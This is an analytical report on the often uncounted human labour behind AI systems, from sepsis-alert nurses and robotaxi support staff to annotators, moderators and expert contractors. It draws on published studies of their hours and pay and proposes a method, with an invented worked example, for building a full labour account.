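The best-documented hospital case is Sepsis Watch, which Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced in November 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors can treat if they recognise it early. Every hour, the software estimates each emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, monitor the results on a tablet. They review each flagged patient's chart and phone the emergency physician, who decides whether to treat. If treatment starts, the nurse tracks whether staff complete each step.

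Elish and Watkins argue in *Repairing Innovation* (2020) that a new AI system breaks working relationships, which people must repair before the system is useful. At Duke, this repair work fell mostly to nurses, who had to call senior physicians to suggest diagnoses for patients the nurses had not seen. Nurses do not normally suggest diagnoses to senior physicians, and one recalled thinking, "Are you kidding me?" (Hao, *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, 2023). Head nurses held pizza parties to win their colleagues over.

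Sandhu and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses had worked out their own methods for the calls:

- They read the patient's chart first and mentioned a detail from it, to show that they were not making a cold call.
- They grouped patients from one area of the department into a single call, and avoided ringing just before a shift change.
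- They asked whether it was a good time to talk. If the physician was resuscitating someone, it could take an hour or two to get through.
- They tried to answer questions about why a patient was high-risk, although the software gives no reasons.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020), written by the team that built the system, reports that nurses kept a paper form alongside the tablet. At first, the application limited comments to 80 characters and allowed them only when a nurse moved a patient from one list to another. The team loosened both limits but did not try to replace the paper form.

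The calls made work for physicians too. One said every call was disruptive, and even less helpful when it contained nothing new. Another pointed out that ordering a blood culture reliably led to a call an hour later about an infection the physician already suspected. Whoever took the call then had to find the junior doctor and the bedside nurse to pass the message on.

Some of this labour was a good use of time. Physicians said they often ignored automatic pop-up alerts but paid attention to a person, and one nurse preferred the new role to turning and cleaning patients on the ward. The interviews also helped the hospital remove wasted work, so nurses no longer have to call when the physician has clearly ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

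Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that Elish and Watkins wondered whether care had improved because of the alerts or because nurses kept reminding physicians about sepsis. If the reminders accounted for most of the improvement, a hospital that bought the software but spent less on the nurses would lose most of the benefit. Paying nurses to make reminder calls without the software might preserve much of it.

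Sendak and colleagues, who built the system, estimated their own personnel effort at about 8,000 hours, or around four and a half years of full-time work, excluding the many students and trainees who took part. They also give a rare figure for relationship-building, nearly a dozen hours a week in the four weeks before launch. That comes to less than 50 hours and doesn't count the effort nurses put into their calls after launch, which they fitted around their other duties.

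These accounts are only partly independent. Sandhu and Elish both co-wrote the builders' paper, the builders had invited both research groups to study the system, and 4 of the 15 people whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped design it. The accounts' agreement about what the nurses did is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected researchers would be, although the physicians' frank complaints suggest that the interviewees were not protecting the project.

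### Where a taxi driver's tasks go

At Duke, existing staff took on the new tasks. When a company removes a worker altogether, researchers can trace where that worker's old tasks went. Kaplan and colleagues did this in their 2023 study, which covers nine functions of a taxi service. They took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts and used two earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. The driver of a conventional taxi performs six of the nine functions:

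| The driver's function | Who performs it in a robotaxi service |
|---|---|
| Driving | The vehicle |
| Collecting the fare | The app |
| Cleaning and refuelling | A service technician |
| Answering passengers' questions | A remote assistant and the app |
| Dealing with accidents and breakdowns | A field support agent |
| Helping disabled riders, entertaining passengers and settling conflicts | Nobody in particular |

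The list includes examples of the distributing, consolidating and scaffolding that Kaplan and colleagues describe in their 2026 article. Three kinds of worker now share the tasks a taxi driver did besides driving. The remote assistant combines customer service with safety reminders, such as asking a passenger to fasten her seat belt. Helping the software through a confusing scene is a new task, because taxi drivers didn't need that help.

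The last row of the table shows a problem for cost comparisons. Some companies are working on automatic ramps and wheelchair restraints, but one expert said that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part". When nobody does a task any more, labour hours per ride fall, but the service gets worse for the people who relied on it. Comparing only the cost per ride would count this as a saving.

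Interviews also revealed a role that someone studying only the app would have missed. Although apps match passengers to cars, some robotaxi companies still employed dispatchers to spread the vehicles around the city so that nobody waited too long. The study does not estimate how many people work in any of these roles.

### How far to trust the method

Field researchers usually report categories of work instead of hours. They study few sites, mainly one laboratory, one hospital, one ride service and, for the most part, one software company, and they rarely choose them at random. They can study only organisations that are willing to let an observer in. Duke was proud of its Sepsis Watch alerts, and a hospital where nurses ignored such alerts might have refused.

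The researchers are also looking for hidden work, and a study that found none would probably be harder to publish, so the published cases cannot show how often automated systems run without it. Miller calls machine autonomy a performance and denies that it is a real feature, which goes further than the evidence allows. The operator behind the hug shows that one demonstration was staged, but the team did eventually get the robot to open a bottle by itself. Interviewees may also exaggerate a burden when a sympathetic listener asks about it, which would partly offset the tendency to forget small tasks.

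Sohn and colleagues warn against responding to their findings with more metrics or surveillance of the drivers. Recording every apology a driver makes would give the driver one more thing to manage. A company that wants to count working hours can avoid most of this by observing a small sample of shifts, with the workers' consent, instead of logging everyone all the time.

Field studies can find tasks that a cost model would otherwise omit. Omitting a task amounts to estimating its cost as zero. Kaplan and colleagues sensibly mapped the functions of a taxi service in 2023 before publishing their cost model in 2024.

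For Sepsis Watch, field studies and the builders' records together give most of the list and some of the frequencies, but almost none of the times:

| Task | Times a day | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse reviews a flagged patient | About 21 (14 who meet the criteria for sepsis, 7 at high risk) | No figure |
| Nurse phones the physician | From 1 to 21, depending on the account | Brief, according to physicians |
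| Nurse tries again when the physician is busy | No figure | A wait of up to two hours, little of it work |
| Nurse follows up on treatment | Once or more per confirmed patient | No figure |
| Physician tells the rest of the team | No figure | No figure |

The second row varies so widely because Hao reports a single daily call about several patients, the nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed described grouped calls, and in the builders' account nurses discuss every flagged patient with a physician.

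Even so, the list is enough for a rough estimate of the nurses' time. The hospital decided that one nurse should handle at most four high-risk alerts an hour, which implies no more than 15 minutes for each. If a review and its call take 5 minutes, 21 patients need 105 minutes a day, or about 640 hours a year. At 15 minutes each, they need about 1,920 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. At that rate, the nurses' time would exceed the 8,000 hours of development in a little over four years. Neither annual estimate includes following up on treatment or any of the physicians' time. A cost model that leaves out the nurses would count their labour as zero, even though the interviews show that they do this work.

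## Pay and working time of annotators and moderators

Robotaxi companies' staffing figures and most cost models leave out the people who label training data. Many of these annotators work through online platforms that pay by the task, so nobody has to record how long a task took. Researchers have timed the work with browser plugins and surveyed workers about it. Company finances show what AI developers spend on annotation, but not the hours worked.

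### Timing unpaid work on Mechanical Turk

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where clients, called requesters, post small paid tasks such as tagging a picture or transcribing a receipt. Many tasks supply data for AI, while others are surveys for academics or marketers. Requesters pay for submitted work only if they approve it. Workers earn nothing for tasks they return unfinished or for time spent looking for tasks.

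*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses logs from a plugin that workers had chosen to install to see which tasks paid well. The logs record when 2,676 workers accepted, submitted or returned 3.8 million tasks from September 2014 to January 2017. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, based on the total time between accepting tasks and submitting or returning them. Only 4% of workers earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

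This calculation can understate or overstate hourly pay. Workers often accept several tasks at once to stop others from taking them, so the same minutes can count two or three times, which makes pay look lower. The calculation also leaves out time spent searching between tasks, which makes pay look higher. To correct for the double counting, Hara and colleagues merged overlapping tasks into one session, which raised the median to $2.11 an hour. Counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks as work lowered it to $1.99.

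The breakdown of the unpaid time is less certain. Returned tasks took up 45,778 hours, gaps between tasks 4,603 hours and rejected tasks only 240 hours, but the logs showed whether the requester had approved the work for just 30% of tasks. A returned task took a median of 28 seconds but an average of more than six minutes, so a small number of very long ones account for most of the hours. Counting overlapping time only once cuts the total for all tasks from about 144,000 hours to 98,000, so some of these long tasks probably sat in a queue while the worker did something else. The figure for gaps is probably too low, since it leaves out any search that lasted more than a minute. Rejections may also lead to more unpaid work than the 240 hours recorded. Many requesters accept only people with a high approval rate, so workers may return a task unpaid if they think it might be rejected.

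Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, measured unpaid time more directly, using a plugin that recorded which Mechanical Turk page a worker had open and whether the worker was using it. One hundred workers ran it for a week and completed 40,903 tasks.

| Unpaid work | Median minutes a day | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 13 | Checking earnings, working on tasks that expired before the worker finished |
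| Looking out for work | 11 | Searching, watching particular requesters, managing the queue |
| Unclear tasks | 6 | Starting tasks and returning them, previewing tasks, sending questions |

The median worker spent 67 minutes a day on paid tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid work. Counting the unpaid work lowered the median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. The times matter more than the wage for a labour account, because a client who adds up only the paid task times misses about a third of the hours worked.

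To keep their estimate conservative, the researchers left out breaks and the time spent reading instructions, because scholars disagree about whether these count as paid work. They recruited volunteers through a task posted on the site and mailing lists for earlier studies. The volunteers could see their own figures on a dashboard all week, which may have changed their habits. More experienced workers did less unpaid work. The 21 with Amazon's "master" status spent 24 minutes a day on it, compared with 43 for everyone else.

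Before the study, the workers estimated that they spent a median of two hours a day on unpaid work. Toxtli and colleagues put the typical overestimate at only 14%, but that is hard to reconcile with a measured median of 33 minutes, so the size of the error is unclear. The overestimate is still a useful warning about surveys. Robot engineers seem to have undercounted repair work that felt like tinkering, whereas platform workers may overstate unpaid work that they resent.

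### What data workers report

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America, provides recent figures for the United States. The union and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year for someone who works every week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for that time.

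An annotator on the median wage and hours who also waits eight hours without pay earns $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Waymo's remote assistants also wait between requests, but the company pays them for that time and includes it in the payroll as standby, whereas annotators' unpaid waiting does not appear in any accounts. Estimated task times can also be misleading, as more than half of the respondents who work to them said they were often too short to do the task accurately.

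The union wants to organise these workers, and people with complaints are probably more likely to answer its survey. Its waiting-time figures may therefore be too high, but the browser logs from Mechanical Turk suggest that the unpaid time is real.

Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025), in *Data Work in Egypt*, surveyed a larger group, with up to 948 people answering each question. On average, respondents spent 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned $58.76 a month, which the researchers calculated as $1.22 an hour. They note that this monthly income is less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of about $147.

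That comparison sets part-time earnings against a full-time wage. At $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would pay about $211 a month, more than both the minimum wage and the average Egyptian salary of about $195. The hourly rate is ordinary for Egypt, and the bigger problem is that the hours are few and irregular. Nearly half of respondents had earned less than $30 in the previous month, and 4% had earned more than $300. When the researchers grouped people by how much their income varied over three months, the largest group had extreme variation, although the calculation treated months without data as months without earnings.

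Collecting payment also takes effort. One Egyptian worker said a platform held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and that there was another wait for the transfer to a bank card. In the survey, 120 people said they used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to collect what platforms owed them. The survey also covers work that has little to do with AI, such as liking videos to make an account look popular, so its averages describe platform workers in general better than they describe annotators.

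The time people spend learning the work is even harder to count. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers and trainers in Bangladesh, recruited partly through training centres. Workers rented computers in internet cafés, followed video tutorials in languages they hardly knew and took dozens of badly paid tasks to raise their ranking on a platform. Only 15 of the 34 did annotation, and recruiting through training centres favours people who are still learning, so the interviews show that unpaid training exists but can't be used to estimate the average time workers spend on it.

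Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale, studied Venezuelans who turned to data work during their country's economic collapse. In *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Posada recalls choosing Venezuela after a colleague noticed how much traffic to data work platforms came from there. Because of the pandemic, Posada had to do the research online from 2020. Posada's book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), argues that the platforms profit from economic crisis. If so, low pay reflects how few other jobs workers can find more than how hard the task is or how long it takes.

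Moderators who work for outsourcing companies have fixed shifts, so their hours should be easier to establish. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) received 81 answers to a questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union helped to write and sent through its network. Nearly all respondents who gave a location were in Kenya. Contracts set more than eight hours a day for 27 of 61 respondents, but 38 of 62 said they worked more than eight. Of the 58 who answered the question on pay, 34 earned between $251 and $500 a month. For a 40-hour week that is $1.45 to $2.89 an hour, and an unpaid ninth hour each day would cut the hourly rate by 11%.

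In all, 47 of the 58 (81%) earned $500 or less. The paper gives 72%, apparently because it left out the five people who earned less than $100. Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that their sample is representative. Five of the paper's eight authors are union officials who say they lost their jobs for speaking up, and 67 of the 81 respondents were out of work. Former employees may be angrier than current ones, but they are also freer to talk. Of the 63 people who described their problems, 52 mentioned fear of reprisals and 42 mentioned strict confidentiality agreements. In Bangladesh, too, clients and platforms made workers sign such agreements and sometimes threatened legal action against those who claimed credit for their work. Surveys of current workers therefore probably miss some of the people who have the most to report.

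Low hours are not always a sign of hardship. Nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had another job, and many said they liked working from home. According to the American union's report, workers also value flexible and accessible work, and Bangladeshi workers often saw platform work as a prestigious technology job. When tasks are scarce, however, workers with flexible hours have to keep checking whether there is anything to do. This search was the second-largest block of unpaid time in the 2021 logs.

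### Experts at $100 an hour and more

AI developers also pay lawyers, doctors and engineers to write and grade answers in their own fields. Mercor, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023, recruits them as contractors for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that build AI models. About two thirds of the revenue goes to the contractors, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

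Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $2.3 million a day. Other reports are consistent with that figure. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarises a Bloomberg article that put the payments at more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, and Moneywise's *‘Workers are treated like cattle’* cites a Bloomberg report of more than $2 million. These figures may all come from Mercor, which was raising money from investors at the time, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

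Nobody outside the company knows how many hours of work the money bought. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, from lawyers to cooks. The table shows what $409 million would buy at four assumed average rates, counting 1,040 paid hours in half a year as a full-time job.

| Average hourly rate | Hours in six months | Full-time equivalents | Hours a week for each of 30,000 people |
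|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 20.5 million | 19,700 | 26 |
| $50 | 8.2 million | 7,900 | 10 |
| $100 | 4.1 million | 3,900 | 5 |
| $200 | 2.0 million | 2,000 | 3 |

Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes tens of thousands of experts on part-time contracts, which is compatible with all four rows. Mercor advertised rates of $20 to $185 an hour in late 2025, so the lower rows are at least as plausible as the higher ones.

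In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If five million people had shared $409 million, each would have received about $82 in six months, so the network probably includes many people who signed up but have done little or no work. Foody also writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on employee salaries. That comparison leaves out contractors' pay, the company's largest known cost, because contractors are not employees. A reader could therefore easily conclude that Mercor spends more on machines than on people.

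According to the Chinese summary, Mercor's gross margin was 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% for 2030. At a 56% margin, contractors could receive at most 44% of revenue. An analyst who still assumed they received two thirds would overestimate their hours by about half.

The highest rates in the news are mostly advertised maximums. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) gives $100 an hour or more for professionals in general. Surge AI has offered up to $1,000 for the time of startup chief executives and venture capital partners. None of these reports gives the number of hours anyone worked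 at the top rate.

### Why one average wage misleads

Bloomberg's reporting on expert pay included a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor earned in a week, according to EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026). An average of the two would describe neither. The figures from surveys, logs and job listings also measure different things:

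| Workers | Hourly pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian platform workers (Raymond and colleagues) | $1.22 | Average |
| Kenyan moderators (Pidoux and colleagues) | $1.45 to $2.89 | Most common pay band, converted at 40 hours a week |
| Mechanical Turk, 2014 to 2017 (Hara and colleagues) | About $2 | Median, with some unpaid time counted |
| Mechanical Turk, 2021 (Toxtli and colleagues) | $2.83 | Median, with unpaid time counted |
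| US data workers (Communications Workers of America) | $15 | Median for paid hours only |
| Mercor contractors, late 2025 (Slashdot) | $20 to $185 | Advertised range |
| Civil rights attorneys (PYMNTS) | $400 | Advertised maximum |

If an AI developer buys 1,000 hours of image labelling at $2 an hour and ten hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, it pays $6,000 for 1,010 hours of work. The average is $5.94 an hour, a rate that nobody in the project earns. The lawyer works 1% of the hours but accounts for two thirds of the cost. Someone estimating the hours from the total bill alone would get 15 if they assumed that everyone earned $400 an hour, or 3,000 if they assumed $2.

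Averages from a single data set can differ widely. In the Mechanical Turk logs that Hara and colleagues analysed, the average requester paid $11.58 an hour, while the median worker earned about $2. The requester average leaves out returned tasks, which pay nothing, and gives every requester equal weight, whether they posted one task or, like the largest, more than 400,000. A few requesters who posted huge numbers of low-paid tasks accounted for much of the work, which lowered workers' earnings but had little effect on the requester average.

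### Labelling abuse for ChatGPT

Some annotation is safety work. In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company with staff in Kenya, to label passages of text describing sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI used the labels to train software that could detect such text and keep it away from ChatGPT's users. Time magazine revealed the arrangement in January 2023, reporting that the contracts were worth about $200,000 in total and that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of labelling, while the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

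The workers received 11% to 16% of the contract rate. Sama told Time that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The workers' pay figures are also after tax. Mercor's contractors, who receive about two thirds of its revenue, mostly supply their own workplace. The gap between 16% and two thirds therefore overstates the difference between the two companies' profits.

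The gap between the contract rate and the wage matters for anyone estimating hours from spending. At the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of labelling. An analyst who knew only the sum and the reported wage of less than $2 an hour would calculate more than 100,000 hours. Even the 16,000 probably leaves out some of the human labour, since the hours of quality checkers and team leaders seem to have been included in the price rather than counted separately.

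For OpenAI, this work would have been a line in a supplier's invoice. An hourly price does not show that workers spent whole shifts reading descriptions of abuse, which they told Time had left lasting mental scars. Sama said that its staff could see trained therapists, and it ended the work in early 2022, months ahead of schedule.

### Harm that arrives after the invoice

Social media moderators see similar material, often as pictures and video. In the African survey, 54 of the 63 people who described their problems reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. They chose from a list that the union had helped to write, so their answers show that these complaints are common among the union's contacts, but not how many were ill.

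Clinical evidence comes from a lawsuit against Sama and Meta, which owns Facebook. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Kenya. He examined only people who were suing and agreed to an assessment, and he had no comparison group of workers in other jobs. The diagnoses are good evidence that many moderators became seriously ill, but they do not give a rate for the whole workforce. Pidoux and colleagues report that the union's members and hundreds of other moderators are pursuing cases against Meta over conditions at its subcontractors.

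In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators over psychological injuries. The settlement covered about 11,250 people, or roughly $4,600 each before legal fees. If each had worked one full-time year of 2,080 hours, it would add $2.22 to the cost of every hour. Contractors' invoices for those hours could not have included this amount, because Facebook paid it years later as a legal settlement. The sum also excludes whatever moderators spent on treatment or lost in earnings beyond their share.

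A settlement of the same size per person would be far larger relative to wages in Kenya. Adding $2.22 an hour to a wage of $1.45 to $2.89 would raise the cost of a moderator's time by 77% to 153%.

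## How to build a full labour account

Total cost of ownership covers what the buyer of a system pays, while research on invisible labour counts what anyone contributes to the system or bears because of it, including people who never appear on an invoice. The two approaches can therefore give different totals for the same work without either being wrong.

The American annotator described earlier earns $435 a week for 29 paid hours and waits another eight hours unpaid. The AI company's accountant records $435 and 29 hours, while a researcher who studies the annotator's week records 37 hours. If the company hired the annotator and paid for the waiting at the same $15 an hour, the accountant's total would rise to $555 and the researcher's would stay at 37 hours. If the company then moved the annotator back to the platform, the accountant would report a saving of $120 a week and the researcher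 would report no change.

The company can use the accountant's figure to set a budget, while the researcher's figure shows how much human time the labelling needs. A full labour account has to include both figures and identify the hours that explain the difference between them.

### How statisticians count housework

National statisticians have a similar problem with housework, because GDP leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care. When a parent takes a job and hires a nanny, GDP grows by both wages, although somebody was already looking after the child. *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, Payne's guidance for a revision of the international rules on national accounts, gives this overstated growth as one reason to measure unpaid work. *Time-use and economic activity* (2025) points out that technical change often moves tasks the other way,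 from the money economy into households. This happens when a customer takes over checking an AI system's answers from a company's employee.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates the value of housework every year. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, describe the method. The hours come from a survey that collects about 9,000 one-day diaries a year. The statisticians add up the time people spend on seven activities, including cooking, shopping and child care, and multiply it by the wage of paid household workers such as nannies. They then add a value for the use of appliances and other durable goods. The labour part works out as follows:

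- 2019: 300 billion hours × $10.93 = $3.28 trillion.
- 2020: 308 billion hours × $12.71 = $3.91 trillion.

The dollar value of Americans' housework rose by 19% during the pandemic, but the hours rose by less than 3%. Most of the increase came from the higher wage used to value those hours, so the dollar figures alone would greatly overstate how much more housework people did. An account of AI labour should therefore always show hours next to money.

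The Bureau of Economic Analysis leaves housework out of GDP but publishes an extended total that includes it. Household production made up 16% of that extended total in 2024, according to the bureau's *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*. A draft chapter of the United Nations' 2025 rules for national accounts also puts unpaid housework in extended accounts. Readers can use whichever total suits their question, and an AI company could likewise publish both an ordinary and an extended total of its labour.

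### Whose hours to count

Statisticians separate housework from leisure with a test that Margaret Reid devised in 1934. An activity is work if the household could hire someone else to do it and get the same benefit, which is true of cooking but not of sleeping.

The test also works for AI systems. A passenger who closes a robotaxi's door is doing work, because Waymo has paid couriers to do the same thing. Checking an invoice that software has entered into a firm's accounts is work, because the firm could pay a bookkeeper to do it. Telling a chatbot what you would like for dinner is not work, because nobody else can know what you want.

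Reid's test does not settle how far back to count labour. For example, AI developers train models on Wikipedia, and Payne classes unpaid writing for it as household production. A workable limit is to count the hours that people spend because the system exists. That includes time spent by annotators and by police officers who move stalled robotaxis, but not by Wikipedia's volunteers, who write for human readers and would do so if no AI system existed. Some writers believe that AI companies owe them money for using their text, but that is a claim about ownership, which counting hours cannot settle.

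### Waiting, spreading and sharing

Standby time is also hard to measure in household surveys. In American time diaries from 2004 to 2019, parents of children under 13 spent an average of 91 minutes a day actively caring for them and another 293 minutes responsible for a child while doing something else. Questions about people's main activity alone captured less than six minutes of this supervision a day.

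Bridgman and colleagues leave on-call care out of their account, partly because employers usually pay less for on-call time and nobody knows what discount to apply. Payne recommends including it on a separate line. A company can work out the discount for its own staff from what it pays them for standby. Unpaid standby is harder to value, for example when a customer stays near a laptop in case an agent needs an answer. Payne's approach suits that case better, since readers who doubt the figure can subtract it.

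For overlapping tasks, Payne counts an hour once if one hired person could do them all at once, and twice if the household would need to hire two people. The minibus drivers' apologies therefore add no hours to the account.

Annotation happens mostly before a system goes into service, so an account has to spread that labour over later use, as household statisticians spread the cost of a washing machine over its working life. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a study of how research papers describe human annotation, provides an example. Twelve people labelled 72 annotation tasks by hand, at an estimated €6,300 in staff time. The researchers used these labels to choose and test a language model, which then labelled 2,667 other tasks for €8,300.

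The human labour costs €87.50 a task if it is charged only to the 72 tasks. If it is spread over the 2,667 tasks, it costs €2.36 a task and the model costs another €3.11, so human labour makes up 43% of the total. That share would fall if the researchers ran the same model on another year's papers, and rise if they switched to a new model and had to test it again. The account should therefore include a yearly cost for renewal, with the assumed working life based on how long earlier versions lasted.

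Staff who serve several products need another rule for dividing their hours. Suppose a monitoring desk works 12,000 hours a year for two products, with 2,000 hours spent on alerts from each and 8,000 on standby. If the company assigned each product only the hours it would save by dropping that product, it might assign 2,000 to each and leave the standby hours out of both accounts. Dividing all 12,000 hours in proportion to the hours spent on alerts gives each product 6,000, so the two accounts add up to the total hours worked.

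Figures for unpaid hours have to come from surveys or browser logs, and the hours differ between groups of workers. An account should state which source it uses and give the hours as a range.

How much of users' checking time to count depends on the purpose of the account. A count of the human labour a system needs should include all of it, while a comparison with a human service should include only the time beyond what users would spend checking that service's work.

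### Three prices for an hour

The simplest price is the wage the worker receives. It shows what the company spends, but it values unpaid hours at zero, so unpaid work counted in the account's total hours adds nothing to its total cost.

Replacement cost, the price of hiring someone to do the same work, solves that problem, and Payne recommends it for national accounts. The result depends on whose wage is used. An earlier draft from the United Nations suggests specialist wages but allows an apprentice's rate where the average tradesperson's would be too high. ISWGNA's *Guidance note on unpaid household activities*, a version of the same guidance, warns against using the pay of highly qualified people. By the same logic, the right price for checking an invoice is a bookkeeper's wage, even if the firm's owner does it.

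An hour of the owner's time may be worth much more, a value economists call the opportunity cost. It helps an owner decide whether to use the software, but as a measure of labour it has the odd result that the same check costs more when a richer person does it.

A third option is to price labour at the wage in the country where the company sells the product, so an hour of labelling in Nairobi is valued at what it would cost in Chicago. This price is useful for comparing a system with the American workers it replaces, because it shows whether the system needs less labour or only cheaper labour. It is not useful for budgeting, because no company pays this amount.

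An account of AI labour has to state the hourly rate it uses for each kind of work, because the rates reported for people who train AI systems range from about $1 to $400. The choice of wage may matter little in household accounts. *Households' invisible input to the economy* (Marszalek, 2025) found that using different wages did not change the share of unpaid work in Poland's total household production.

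### An invented service, counted twice

The full calculation has one term for work done in advance and one for each kind of work that continues:

labour cost per unit = (one-off hours × wage ÷ units served over the system's life) + the sum of (hours per unit × wage) for renewal, monitoring, correction, unpaid work and users' checking

Without the wages, the same formula gives labour hours per unit.

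All the numbers in this example are invented. A company sells an AI agent that enters suppliers' invoices into small firms' accounts, and it handles 1.2 million invoices a year. The original annotation took 24,000 paid hours and should last three years. The monitoring desk is the one described above. Annotators work one unpaid hour for every four paid ones, and customers take a minute to check each entry. The account values the unpaid hours at replacement cost.

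| Work | Hours a year | Minutes per invoice | Price of an hour | Cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotation, spread over three years | 8,000 | 0.40 | $5 | 3.3 cents |
| Renewal of annotation | 4,000 | 0.20 | $5 | 1.7 cents |
| Half of the monitoring desk | 6,000 | 0.30 | $30 | 15.0 cents |
| Correction by the company's staff | 2,000 | 0.10 | $30 | 5.0 cents |
| **Narrow total: what the company pays for** | 20,000 | 1.00 | | 25.0 cents |
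| Annotators' unpaid time | 3,000 | 0.15 | $5 | 1.3 cents |
| Customers' checking | 20,000 | 1.00 | $25 | 41.7 cents |
| **Wide total: everyone's hours** | 43,000 | 2.15 | | 67.9 cents |

The wide total is more than twice the narrow one in hours and nearly three times in money. Changing one choice at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Change to the wide account | Minutes per invoice | Cost per invoice |
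|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.15 | 67.9 cents |
| Leave out customers' checking | 1.15 | 26.3 cents |
| Charge the whole monitoring desk to this product | 2.45 | 82.9 cents |
| Price annotation at $15, an American rate | 2.15 | 80.4 cents |
| Leave out the desk's standby time | 1.95 | 57.9 cents |
| Replace the annotated data after one year | 3.15 | 76.3 cents |
| Leave out annotators' unpaid time | 2.00 | 66.7 cents |

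The number the company is least likely to know is how long customers spend checking. An error of 30 seconds in that estimate changes the total cost by 21 cents, more than any other choice in the table. Timing a sample of customers would therefore improve this account more than another month of work on the company's own records.

The choices rank differently by hours than by cost. Replacing the annotated data after one year adds a minute per invoice, the same as customers' checking, but only 8 cents because annotators earn so little. Annotation makes up 35% of the hours in the wide account but 9% of the cost.

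Comparing the two totals also shows when a saving only moves work to other people. If the company dismisses its correction staff and customers spend the same 2,000 hours fixing the errors themselves, the narrow cost falls from 25 cents to 20. The wide total stays at 2.15 minutes, and its cost falls by less than a cent.

### What existing reports record

Companies and researchers already have several ways to report parts of such an account. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, a standard set of questions about a dataset, including who collected the data and how much they were paid. In its 2021 paper checklist, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors for the estimated hourly wage of research participants and the total amount spent on their pay. Dividing the total by the wage gives the number of paid hours, so an author who spent $6,000 at $15 an hour paid for 400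 hours.

In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, introduced its own checklist based on the NeurIPS one. Reporting was poor before then. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine learning papers and found that none of those using crowdworkers mentioned the workers' pay. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) found that none of 45 papers with original human labelling reported paying labellers money. Of these, 31 gave no information about compensation, and 14 reported either authorship of the paper or no compensation.

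Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a clear improvement in papers from the ACL's conferences and journal:

| Annotation tasks | 2018 to 2021 | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No information on compensation | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Authors say that annotators worked for free | 9.0% | 15.3% |
| Authors say that they paid annotators | 28.5% | 48.0% |
| Authors give a specific amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |

More authors now mention payment, but among tasks with paid annotators, the share for which they give a specific amount barely changed, from 64% to 66%. That amount can be a price per task, and readers can't work out an hourly wage from it unless the authors also give the time.

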